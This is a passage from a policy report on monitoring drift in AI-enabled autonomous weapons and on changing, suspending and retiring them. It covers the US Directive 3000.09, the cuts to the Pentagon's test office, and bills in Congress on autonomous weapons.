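- the place, time, weather and any jamming;
- the raw images and sensor data, with the label and confidence for each object;
- every alert, and what the operator did about it;
- attacks that operators rejected or aborted, as well as those they carried out;
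- what the weapon hit, how anyone knows, and how sure they are.

The model version matters because an old model's good results can hide a new model's mistakes. Raw images let analysts check a label later or run a different model on the same scene. Operators' actions matter because people may be correcting the software's mistakes. Cummings points out that every self-driving car company relies on remote human operators, so the cars' safety record is partly due to those operators. Similarly, a drone with a low rate of mistaken attacks may have a poor classifier and an excellent operator, and the rate will rise if a busier operator takes over.

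A loitering munition destroys its own recorder when it explodes, so it has to send its data before impact. Jamming can block that transmission, and it may also be one of the conditions in which the weapon performs worst. Suppose a unit makes 200 attacks with clear signals, at an error rate of 1 per cent, and 100 under jamming, at 7 per cent. That makes 9 errors in 300 attacks, or 3 per cent. If the records of 80 jammed attacks never arrive, the remaining 220 will contain 3.4 errors on average, so the recorded error rate will be about 1.5 per cent, half the true rate, even though every record is accurate.

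### Establishing what a strike hit

After a real strike, someone has to find out what the weapon hit, whereas testers in a trial already know which vehicles are tanks because they put them there. Analysts can compare images from before and after the attack, and study the weapon's last video and any intercepted messages. Troops may reach the site and inspect the wreckage. Residents, hospitals, journalists and aid organisations sometimes know who was in the vehicle, and a force that ignores them will miss errors that are invisible from the air.

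Analysts should judge the target before they see the weapon's label, so that the label does not influence them. They should be able to answer "correct", "wrong" or "unknown", because counting "unknown" as "correct" can hide drift completely. Suppose 9 of 300 attacks hit the wrong target, and investigators can establish the truth about a random third of the 300. On average, they will find 3 errors in 100 known cases, which gives the right rate of 3 per cent. If they count the other 200 attacks as correct, they will get 3 errors in 300, or 1 per cent. A weapon that had a 1 per cent error rate in its tests would then appear not to have got worse.

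The strikes that get assessed are seldom a random sample. Investigators can reach some areas more easily than others, and a destroyed tank is easier to confirm than a burnt-out car whose passengers nobody can identify. If a unit investigates only after a complaint, it learns most about places where people have phones and someone to call. It is better to fully investigate a random sample of strikes, whatever the first report said, and to publish the number whose outcomes remain unknown next to the error rate.

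### How many errors should raise an alarm

A weapon that makes no errors in 300 attacks could still have a true error rate as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same limit applies to trials before approval.

Now suppose that tests found a rate of 1 per cent and drift has raised it to 3 per cent. The expected number of errors in 300 attacks goes from 3 to 9, but the actual number varies by chance. For rare errors that occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k errors when λ are expected:

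P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Adding up these probabilities shows how well different alarms would work:

| Alarm sounds at | Chance of a false alarm (rate still 1%) | Chance of catching the rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 18% | 95% |
| 7 errors | 3% | 79% |
| 9 errors | 0.4% | 54% |

An alarm at seven errors seems a reasonable compromise, although it misses a tripled error rate about one time in five. A force that makes 300 attacks a month and checks every month has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If its error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, it will make about 11 mistaken attacks on average before an end-of-month count sets off the alarm.

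These figures hold only if investigators find every error. If they find only half, they will count about 4.5 errors after the rise instead of 9, and the alarm's chance of detecting the rise drops from 79 to 17 per cent. Errors may also come in clusters, such as five in one foggy week. Clusters make false alarms more common than the table shows, but they give investigators a clue about the cause.

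Many weapons are used much less often. A force that makes 30 attacks a year needs ten years to reach 300, and by then the software, the enemy and probably the war will have changed. In a single year, a weapon with a 3 per cent error rate has a 41 per cent chance of making no errors. An alarm set at two errors would go off falsely about 4 per cent of the time, much like the alarm set at seven, but would detect the rise in errors only 23 per cent of the time.

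A force with a rarely used weapon has to find other evidence:

- **Pooled records.** Ten units with 30 attacks each have 300 between them, provided that they use the same version and record the same things. Averaging can hide a problem that only one unit has, such as snow.
- **Labels that didn't lead to an attack.** A drone may label thousands of vehicles for each one it attacks, and analysts can check a random sample of them. The sample needs plenty of vehicles labelled "tank", since those are the mistakes that kill people.
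- **Regular range trials.** A unit can fly the fielded version against known vehicles every few months. Nobody dies if it makes a mistake, but the range may not resemble the front.
- **Changes in the inputs.** If the monitor used to flag 2 per cent of vehicles as unfamiliar and now flags 6 per cent, the count in a month with 2,000 vehicles goes from about 40 to 120. Chance alone would seldom push it much past 60, so analysts can see the change without knowing the truth about a single strike.

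Input checks can miss a change in what the images mean. If civilians start driving abandoned army trucks, the images will look just like those in the training data, but the label "military vehicle" will now be wrong. Someone on the ground is likely to notice this before any software detects it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense gives monitoring duties to several offices in Directive 3000.09:

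| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| The service or agency that owns the weapon, with the research under secretary and the test director | Provide for monitoring, to find out when changes in the design or operating environment call for more testing |
| The director of operational test and evaluation | Set standards for collecting data after fielding, and for programmes' own monitoring and assessment |
| The chief digital and AI officer | Monitor and evaluate the AI in these weapons and advise the defence secretary |
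| The three officials who approve fielding | Verify that a monitoring regime is in place for changes in environment, data inputs and use |

Programmes must collect data after the first operational tests, as the test director instructs, and test any later changes to make sure critical safety features still work.

The directive's definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming and unexpected battlefield situations, as well as faults in hardware and code. A programme that logs only software crashes would therefore miss much of what that definition covers.

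The owning service's duties apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. The three senior officials do not review exempt weapons, such as the imaginary ship's gun, so no senior official outside the ordinary acquisition process has to confirm that monitoring exists for them. The directive also sets no error rate that should trigger new tests, no minimum number of records and no interval between checks, so a service could comply on paper with monitoring that rarely leads to retesting.

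Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* described a move in the Army towards making the commands that receive AI systems responsible for monitoring them and feeding the results back into the risk assessment. Mutuel's office, which handles safety for Army aviation and missiles, had also begun adapting its rules on problem reports and anomalies to AI. The receiving commands know the local conditions best, but each sees only its own share of the attacks, so somebody above them has to pool the data.

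The White House has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive and review it every year, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The annual reviews would be a good time to examine results from the field. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the speed of the first rewrite and asked the Pentagon how it would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies.

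### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to cut its staff and drop functions the law doesn't require. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists the office's authorised civilian posts by area. They total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, published by Warren's office (2026), cites the same report for a fall from 126 posts to 30. That drop of 96 is consistent with the "nearly 100" lost posts in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

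The office also cut the number of weapon programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Hegseth's order stopped a support contract, which cut off access to central test data for about two months. Staff thought that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

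Fast-track programmes get less attention than traditional ones. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that, as of February 2026, the office's list included just 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one such route, the middle tier of acquisition. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand oversight of that route. The directive's testing and monitoring duties still apply to the other programmes, but the services must carry them out with less outside scrutiny.

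Outsiders can also see less than before. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter from Warren and Norcross. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes.

The AI side is understaffed too. As of February 2026, the office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By then the department had reported 378 uses of AI, many of them unrelated to weapons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, recommended that the chief digital and AI officer address these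 staffing needs and define who does what in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI.

None of this proves that monitoring has failed for any particular weapon. GAO examined the test office's general capacity, not its work on autonomous weapons after fielding, and the services may keep good records of their own. But there appear to be no published error rates, alarm thresholds or monitoring results for any fielded US autonomous weapon, so people outside the department can't check how well monitoring works.

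### Audits, incident reports and investigations

Statistical analysis requires many events, but three procedures help people learn from a single one. In an *audit*, someone examines records on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An *incident report* describes one event, and in an *investigation*, people work out why it happened.

An auditor of a drone unit might draw 100 missions at random and compare each log with the video, checking whether the logged position matches the landscape and whether the operator who "confirmed" a target opened the second camera. Even if all 100 logs are accurate, up to about 3 per cent of the unit's logs could be wrong, by the same arithmetic as before. The auditor should choose the missions, because a unit that picks its own sample will probably leave out the messy ones.

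Incident reports should include near misses, in which an operator rejects a target that the classifier misidentified. If operators stop nine in ten of the classifier's mistakes, a unit that reports only mistaken attacks omits most of the evidence of those mistakes. For a weapon with 30 attacks a year, the rejected targets may be the only sign of drift.

After a mistaken attack, an investigation of the software could go like this:

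1. Save the raw data and the exact software version before anyone installs an update.
2. Run the same images through the same model. A frozen model should repeat its mistake. If it doesn't, the fault may lie in the sensor, the link or the log.
3. Change one thing at a time, such as the snow on the roof or the angle of the camera, to find out what caused the wrong label.
4. Check whether the monitor raised an alert, and what the operator could see.
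5. Search old records for similar images, to find earlier mistakes that nobody noticed.
6. Warn every other unit with the same version.

The last step in monitoring is to send the findings to whoever decides on new tests, changes or withdrawal. This is urgent because all the drones that run one model share its faults, so a bad model can make the same mistake on every front on the same day.

### Lessons from self-driving cars

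Since armed forces rarely share their AI failures, Cummings looked for evidence in a field where reporting is compulsory. US regulators require companies to report crashes that happen on public roads while a car's autonomous functions are engaged. Cummings sorted California's crashes from 2023 into four types:

| Type of crash | Share | Anticipated during development? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for something that isn't there and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% | No |
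| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection, such as a pole or a gate | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes |

The two types that developers hadn't anticipated made up 83 per cent of the crashes, and they emerged only once the cars were on real roads. Cummings concludes that armed forces need physical test ranges, because they may never discover such failures if they test only in simulation. For the slow loop, a report form with fixed boxes for known errors will probably miss many failures. The form also needs space for a plain description of what happened, and someone has to read that description.

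The exact percentages should be read with some caution, partly because the data are three years old. The first type is a "possible" false detection, inferred from hard braking, often without a known cause. Human-driven cars are hit from behind in about 30 per cent of their crashes. The higher share for self-driving cars is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that they have more of these crashes per mile, because avoiding other kinds of crash also raises this share.

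The second lesson is to share reports of failures. Airlines shared accident reports in the 1990s, and Cummings considers this the key to solving the problems that came with cockpit automation. Self-driving car companies improve their own software after each crash but compete too fiercely to share what they learn. Secrecy also makes sharing harder for armed forces, but allies that fly the same drone could still exchange a short description of each failure and the conditions that caused it, without revealing where the attack took place.

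Weapons are harder to monitor than cars. Cars drive every day, so evidence of their errors accumulates quickly, while a missile may sit in its launcher for years. A car crash is obvious, and the people involved usually report it, but a mistaken strike can look exactly like a successful one on video, and the victims may have nobody to tell. Few drivers study another car's software in order to fool it, whereas an enemy does study a weapon's, and may stop using a trick during quiet months to keep it out of the records. Cummings's evidence is therefore a better guide to how perception fails, and to what a reporting system should collect, than to how often any weapon will make a mistake.

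## How systems are changed, suspended and retired

When monitoring reveals a fault, a force can change the weapon, suspend its use or retire it. A change is often the most tempting option because engineers may be able to update the software on a thousand drones in an afternoon, but an update can spread a new fault just as quickly. *Change control* is the procedure for working out what a change will affect before anyone installs it.

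### Changing a weapon step by step

Suppose a drone keeps missing tanks under camouflage nets, and its engineers want to retrain the classifier. Change control could go like this:

1. The engineers propose the change in writing, with the reason for it and the version they are starting from.
2. They work out which earlier evidence no longer holds. The old recognition trials are out of date, but trials of the engine still count. Parts that nobody touched may need work too. A monitor that compares new images with stored feature values needs new values, because the retrained network turns the same image into different numbers.
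3. Testers repeat the affected trials, including those with operators.
4. Officials accept the new residual risk, and lawyers review the modification.
5. The programme releases the update to one unit first and records which version each drone carries.
6. Instructors retrain the crews. Operators who have learned to distrust "tank" labels near combine harvesters won't know that the new version confuses bulldozers with tanks.
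7. The programme keeps the old model, its settings and its manual, and checks that they still work. Going back isn't always safe, for example if the old version has a security hole.

The Department of Defense's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, includes a task for the first two steps, in which the contractor examines every proposed change, even a temporary one, for new or altered hazards. The task binds the contractor only if the contract includes it.

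For the third step, Directive 3000.09 tells testers to look for new *operating states*, such as patrolling, diving or flying home. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. Suppose an update lets a drone that is flying home turn back to attack a tank. Both states existed before, but the switch from one to the other is new, and a crew could wrongly assume that a returning drone is harmless.

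### Why retraining has side effects

A toy classifier shows how a repair in one place can cause damage in another. It gives each vehicle a score, and calls anything above zero a tank:

score = 2 × tracks + 2 × barrel + 0 × net − 3

Each feature counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it isn't. A tank under a net, with its barrel hidden, scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the classifier misses it. The perceptron rule, one of the oldest methods of training, corrects a miss by adding 1 to the weight of every visible feature and 1 to the constant. After one correction, the formula is:

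score = 3 × tracks + 2 × barrel + 1 × net − 2

| Vehicle | Visible features | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | Tracks, barrel | 1 (tank) | 3 (tank) |
| Tank under a net | Tracks, net | −1 (missed) | 2 (tank) |
| Bulldozer | Tracks | −1 (not a tank) | 1 (tank) |

The classifier now detects the hidden tank, but it also labels the bulldozer as a tank. None of the new images showed a bulldozer. The correction raised the weight on tracks as well as nets, and the weight on tracks affects how the classifier labels every tracked vehicle.

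If the engineers include the bulldozer in the retraining, and subtract in the same way for each false alarm, the rule settles after four corrections on weights of 2, 2 and 2 and a constant of −3, which classify all three vehicles correctly. Engineers therefore mix old images with new ones, although this protects only the kinds of vehicle in the old images. Real networks share millions of weights between tasks, and a network retrained only on new material can lose much of what it could do before. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

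An overall accuracy figure can hide such damage. Suppose the old model gets 300 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new one gets 200 wrong. The new model may have fixed 180 old errors and introduced 80 new ones. If most of the 80 are buses labelled as tanks, the drone has become more dangerous even though its overall accuracy has improved. Testers can find the new errors with little extra work by comparing the two models' results image by image.

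### When a change needs a new senior review

The US Department of Defense's directive requires some modified versions of approved autonomous weapons to pass both senior reviews again. This applies when the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from the approved ones that the earlier approval doesn't cover the modified version.

The directive doesn't define "substantially". A service that is unsure can ask the department's working group on autonomous weapons for advice. The table applies the test to three updates of a loitering munition that officials have approved for attacking two models of tank in the desert.

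| Update | What differs from the approval | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug fix for a battery display that freezes | None of the five items | Probably not |
| More training images of the same tanks in the desert | The model's weights, and arguably its algorithm | Probably not, if it still does the same job in the same way |
| A move to a snowy theatre where the enemy uses new decoys | Environment and countermeasures | Yes |

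The name of an update is weak evidence of how much it matters. A one-line "bug fix" could change when the munition breaks off an attack, which matters far more than a change to the display. New training images would probably require a review if they taught the munition to attack a third model of tank, because that would change what it targets.

The move to a new theatre needs no new code, but it can probably still trigger a review, because the directive lists a change in the intended environment as a possible trigger. The directive refers to "modified versions" and "variants", so a unit could argue that an unaltered munition is neither, but the environment trigger makes that argument weak. Whether or not there is a review, commanders must use the munition consistently with its testing and approval.

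Updates that each look minor can also add up to a substantial change. If each one changes the label on a random 1 per cent of images, about 18 per cent of images will have had their label changed at least once after 20 updates. The directive's baseline is the version that officials approved, so testers should compare each release with that version as well as with the previous release.

A change of doctrine can matter as much as a change of software. If operators of Anduril's Altius drones no longer had to approve each attack, the drones would probably count as autonomous weapons, even if their code stayed the same. They would then need senior review, unless they qualified for another exemption.

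### Updates in wartime

In war, an enemy can adapt before a test programme finishes. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. Its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible. The more an attack depends on software aboard the weapon, the more reason the defender has to look for decoys that fool it. If the defender finds them, the attacker needs to update the software. The V2U illustrates this pressure to update, but it doesn't show how often either side updates its software or how well they test it.

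Testing an update can also lead to deaths if the old version is making mistakes in the meantime. Suppose a force makes 10 attacks a day. New decoys have raised its rate of mistaken attacks to 6 per cent, and an update should bring it down to 2 per cent. Each day of testing then results in 0.4 extra mistaken attacks. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that the update has a hidden fault, which would raise the rate to 12 per cent and take 20 days to notice. Over those 20 days, a faulty update would cause 20 more mistaken attacks than a sound one, so skipping the tests would add an average of 2.

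On these invented figures, a test that always finds the fault justifies a delay of up to five days, ignoring the time needed to repair a bad update. A longer test would do more harm than it prevents, but only if the drones keep flying as before. A commander could instead keep them away from civilian traffic until the test is over.

Engineers can do a lot of testing in five days if they prepare. They can rerun stored images overnight and use range flights to test the conditions that changed. Officials could also approve a narrow kind of update in advance, such as new images of the same two tanks, provided each release passes a fixed set of tests. That would be much safer than waiving the tests when an update is urgent.

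In the United States, the pressure is to move faster. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy set new timelines for AI development and called for a wartime footing. In a letter about the rewriting of Directive 3000.09, Gallego (2026) asked specifically about revisions that compress testing or speed up fielding.

### Suspending a weapon

A suspension stops people from using a weapon while others find out what is wrong. An operator can abort one attack, and a local commander can usually decline to launch, but only someone with authority over every unit that has the drones can ground all those running a faulty model.

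Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. It doesn't name an official who must decide whether to suspend a fielded weapon, or set a number of errors that would force the decision. The Department of Defense's safety standard comes closer to requiring suspension. If reports from the field reveal a new hazard or a higher risk, the proper authority must accept the revised risk. The standard also requires acceptance before anyone is exposed to a known hazard, which, read strictly, would prohibit using the weapon until that official signs. But the passage on hazards found after fielding doesn't say this explicitly, so a programme could keep using the weapon while it waits for the signature.

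Pausing a weapon should require less evidence than retiring it. A statistical alarm may take months to go off, but one mistake can justify a pause if engineers can reproduce it. If a drone hits a bus and its model repeats the mistake in the laboratory, a commander has good reason to ground every drone that uses that version of the model wherever such buses run, without waiting for a second accident.

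If nobody monitors a weapon, the first evidence for suspending it may be a serious accident. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 military AI projects, including target recognition. Officials on three of them didn't know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to show how common the problem is.

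A suspension can also be too broad. Grounding an attack drone prevents some attacks, but switching off a ship's defensive gun may get the crew killed. The order can instead cover only one software version, region or mode, so that the crew can still use the gun manually.

### Getting the order to every unit

A suspension order should name the affected versions, tell crews exactly what to stop doing and require a reply. If 20 units have 20 drones each and only 18 units confirm that they have stopped, 40 drones may still be flying, and someone has to keep trying to reach their crews.

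For units out of contact, engineers can build in a software key that expires unless headquarters renews it. With a seven-day key, a unit that misses an order to suspend its drones loses the use of them within a week. The average delay is three and a half days if the order comes at a random time between renewals. A one-day key would disable the drones sooner, but an enemy could then ground the whole force by jamming its communications for a day. An expiring key suits an attack drone better than a ship's gun, which has to keep working when the ship is cut off. Neither key can recall a munition that is already in the air without a link.

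The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule protects troops from a hacked supplier or a commercial dispute in the middle of a battle. It also means that a manufacturer that discovers a deadly fault can't shut the system down or send out a repair on its own. Contracts therefore need a deadline for reporting faults, and the government needs someone on duty who can act on the report.

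Investigators should find the cause of a failure before officials lift a drone's suspension, and the repair should go through change control like any other update. A month without incidents during the suspension doesn't show that the problem is fixed, because the drone wasn't flying. If investigators can't find the cause, officials can still return the drone to service with tighter operating limits, such as restricting it to roads that the army has closed to civilians.

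### Retiring a weapon

Retirement is easy to neglect. Assaad and Hepworth's four-stage model leaves it out, and Directive 3000.09 applies to design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and employment but doesn't list retirement. MIL-STD-882E does cover disposal. Neglecting retirement is a problem from the design stage, because designers have to provide for some of the retirement work decades before anyone does it.

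Officials first need to find every weapon by checking serial numbers against the stocks held by combat units, training schools, repair depots, contractors and allies. When ammunition runs short, forgotten weapons can return to service with an obsolete AI model and be used by a crew that never trained on it.

Bomb disposal teams then have to deal with the explosive. Under another optional task in the Department of Defense's standard, the contractor must recommend ways to render the weapon safe and supply the teams with test items and training aids. A programme that omits this task from the contract may have trouble getting the same help later, when the contractor has closed or its engineers have left.

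A drone's classifier may still be in use after the drone is scrapped. Engineers may have copied it into another weapon or used it as the starting point for a new model, so they need a list of every system that contains it. They also have to cancel the access keys that let a drone or control station join the network and download updates. Otherwise, someone who steals an old control station may still be able to connect.

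### Keeping the evidence

Security officers will want to erase everything when a system is retired, but an investigator may ask years later why a drone hit a bus. To answer, engineers need the exact model, the raw images and a computer that can still run the model. The standard requires the government to keep the configuration and documents behind each risk decision "through the life of the system". That period could end before the investigation begins, so the retirement plan should require the records to be kept until a later date.

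A draft defence bill that a U.S. Senate committee approved in June 2026 would set broader rules on records, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and would set up a repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be most useful after a weapon is retired if it kept these reports separately from the weapon programme, whose staff and computers may be gone by then.

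The records need protection too, because videos of strikes and training images can show identifiable civilians. A force could delete the working copies and keep one sealed archive, with a log of everyone who opens it. A digital fingerprint of each file would let investigators check whether anyone has altered it.

### Lost and captured weapons

Some weapons are lost in use before they can be retired. An enemy who captures an intact drone can test thousands of decoys on its classifier, then use the best one in battle. The directive requires anti-tamper protection, and designers can also give each drone its own access key, so that capturing one doesn't give the enemy access to the whole network. They could make the drone erase its model after a crash, but this may also destroy the evidence of why it crashed.

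Units should report a captured drone to the people who run change control as well as to security officers. If the enemy has the classifier, what officials assumed about countermeasures when they approved the weapon may be out of date. The force may then need new tests, a new model or even a new senior review, although its own drones haven't changed.

A drone that lands without exploding endangers whoever finds it. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unexploded ordnance, so other rules govern its clearance. Clearance teams need to know where the drone came down and how to make it safe, and civilians need at least a warning and a picture of the drone. An army may hesitate to publish more than that, because instructions for removing the explosive would also help an enemy who wants to reuse it.

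## Who sets, waives and enforces the procedures

A procedure is binding because an authority imposes it, and that authority can usually relax it. A brigade commander who orders operators to approve every attack can cancel the order over the radio, but no service member can waive the same check if Congress has made it a legal duty. The table uses the United States as its example.

| Source of the rule | Example | Who can change it | Who can waive it | Who finds out |
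|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Article 36 review of new weapons | The member states together; one state alone can only leave | Nobody, unless the treaty allows exceptions | Often nobody outside the state |
| Act of Congress | Notice to Congress of waivers | Congress and the president | Only an official the act names | Congressional committees, auditors, sometimes courts |
| Department directive | Senior review of autonomous weapons | The Department of Defense; the president can order a change | The deputy secretary of defense, for urgent military need | Congressional defence committees |
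| Command order | Weapons tight | The commander who gave it, or a superior | The same people | The chain of command |
| Contract | A supplier's ban on certain uses | Both parties | The party that the term protects | The parties, unless one goes public or to court |

More than one authority can require the same check. For example, a brigade commander may order that an operator approve each tank before a loitering munition attacks it, and that approval may also be the reason the munition is exempt from senior review. A commander who cancels the order to save time may not know that this also ends the exemption. Manuals could prevent this by stating beside each step which authority requires it and who may waive it.

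### Waivers for urgent need

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days each time the deputy secretary waives the senior reviews. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to an older duty to report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

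Because the notice comes after the waiver, a force that makes 10 attacks a day could make 300 before the committees hear of it. The committees can then question officials or try to cut the weapon's funding, but section 1061 doesn't let them cancel the waiver. It also doesn't limit how long a waiver can last, and nobody has to report how the weapon performed without the reviews.

The bigger gap is that the department must notify Congress only when it waives a senior review. It needs no waiver for a ship's gun that is exempt from senior review or a munition that officials class as semi-autonomous. The duty to notify carries over to any directive that replaces the present one, but if the new directive dropped the senior reviews, there would be no waivers to report. Outsiders also can't tell how often the deputy secretary has waived reviews. According to DefenseScoop, the department has disclosed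 little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, and none appears to have come out by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, though the department may have finished a new one and kept it internal, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

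In passages that Gallego quotes, the memorandum's stated aims include eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI. Those passages do not specify whether a senior review counts as such a barrier.

Gallego's letter of 12 June asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to answer six questions within two weeks:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from software that only recommends targets?
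2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to get US forces shut out of allied territory?
3. How does it balance fast adoption against enemies who try to make the weapons hit friends or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
5. Does it brief allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and how often?
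6. Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, have its own staff for this?

The second question also bears on deliberate interference. If the United States could lose an air base over a single accident, an enemy has a reason to cause one, for example by jamming the transponders of allied jets near an American air defence battery. A test programme that covers only unintentional errors would miss this risk. About a week after the letter, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Gallego had not yet had a reply.

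A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This seems to conflict with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, though the official may have meant that a person always decides to launch. If the new version includes a promise to keep a human "in the loop", readers will need to check whether that person approves each attack or only switches the weapon on.

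### Speed, and who carries the risk

The argument for faster approval is strongest for defences against drones, because a weapon still awaiting approval can't protect soldiers on a base under attack. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued a memo in November meant to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons.

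An operator-supervised gun that shoots down drones over a base fits Directive 3000.09's exemption for defending installations, so the directive is probably not the main obstacle to such guns. Loosening it would help offensive weapons more.

Separating waiting from testing also helps. Suppose a gun takes 12 months to approve, nine for meetings and signatures and three for trials, and one more soldier dies each month that troops don't have it. Cutting the nine months to one would save eight lives without losing any evidence about the gun.

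Skipping the trials would save three more soldiers, but the trials might reveal a fault that makes the gun shoot down a friendly helicopter with 12 people aboard. On these invented figures, skipping them would lose more lives on average than it saves if the chance of such a fault is above one in four. Nobody knows that chance before the trials. A commander who can't wait could use the gun immediately in a sector that helicopters avoid, and finish the trials meanwhile.

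Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated six months after officials write it. That is a good reason for the annual reviews that NSPM-11 orders, but a weaker one for shorter trials, because testers have more to check when a system changes quickly.

Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft experiments, oversaw the 2023 update when he worked at the Pentagon. He told NOTUS that he was less worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Armed forces have strong reasons to avoid weapons that fail or kill their own troops, but less reason to notice errors that harm only civilians, who have no representative when officials accept the risk. Horowitz also saw an opening for Congress to write human judgement about the use of force into law.

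### Proposals in Congress

The fullest attempt to do that came on 8 June from two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Much of their bill copies the directive into law, where the department couldn't rewrite it alone. Some of it differs:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons and Reed's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before fielding | Three senior officials | One, the under secretary for research and engineering, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
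| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| How long an approval lasts | Until a substantial change | Three years |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need | The under secretary can waive the updated legal review in a conflict or for a compelling national interest |

The three-year limit is a gain because a weapon whose performance has drifted would have to pass review again even if no alarm had gone off. So would weapons that were exempt under the directive, unless one of the bill's own exemptions covers them. However, a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would also count as approved, and the bill's review provisions don't define how similar it must be.

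Reducing three signatures to one would speed up approval but also remove the under secretary for policy from the decision. The remaining signatory runs the office responsible for developing new military technology, so has a professional interest in seeing that technology reach the troops.

Other parts of the bill need redrafting. It divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels, one for weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to life and one for the rest. These are levels of danger, and the bill doesn't specify what an operator should do at either. The legal waiver is "temporary" but can run "for longer than one year", which sets a minimum where the drafters presumably wanted a maximum.

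The bill covers AI capabilities as well as weapons, so it should apply to software that recommends targets. This matters because errors in data can lead forces to strike the wrong target. According to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran after labelling it a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. But the bill exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", and a department that wanted to avoid a review could argue that targeting software qualifies.

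A further exemption covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The secretary would first have to complete the review, find the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notify Congress. Any one defence committee could then block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This veto would give Congress far more power than section 1061 does, but a court may strike it down. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress veto an executive decision.

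The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, end an attack and take manual control if something fails. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. The House committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and lets it decide the details.

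Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress. They are not binding until both houses pass the same text and it becomes law. At the end of November, the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for the Pentagon's newest project, a command for autonomous warfare.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

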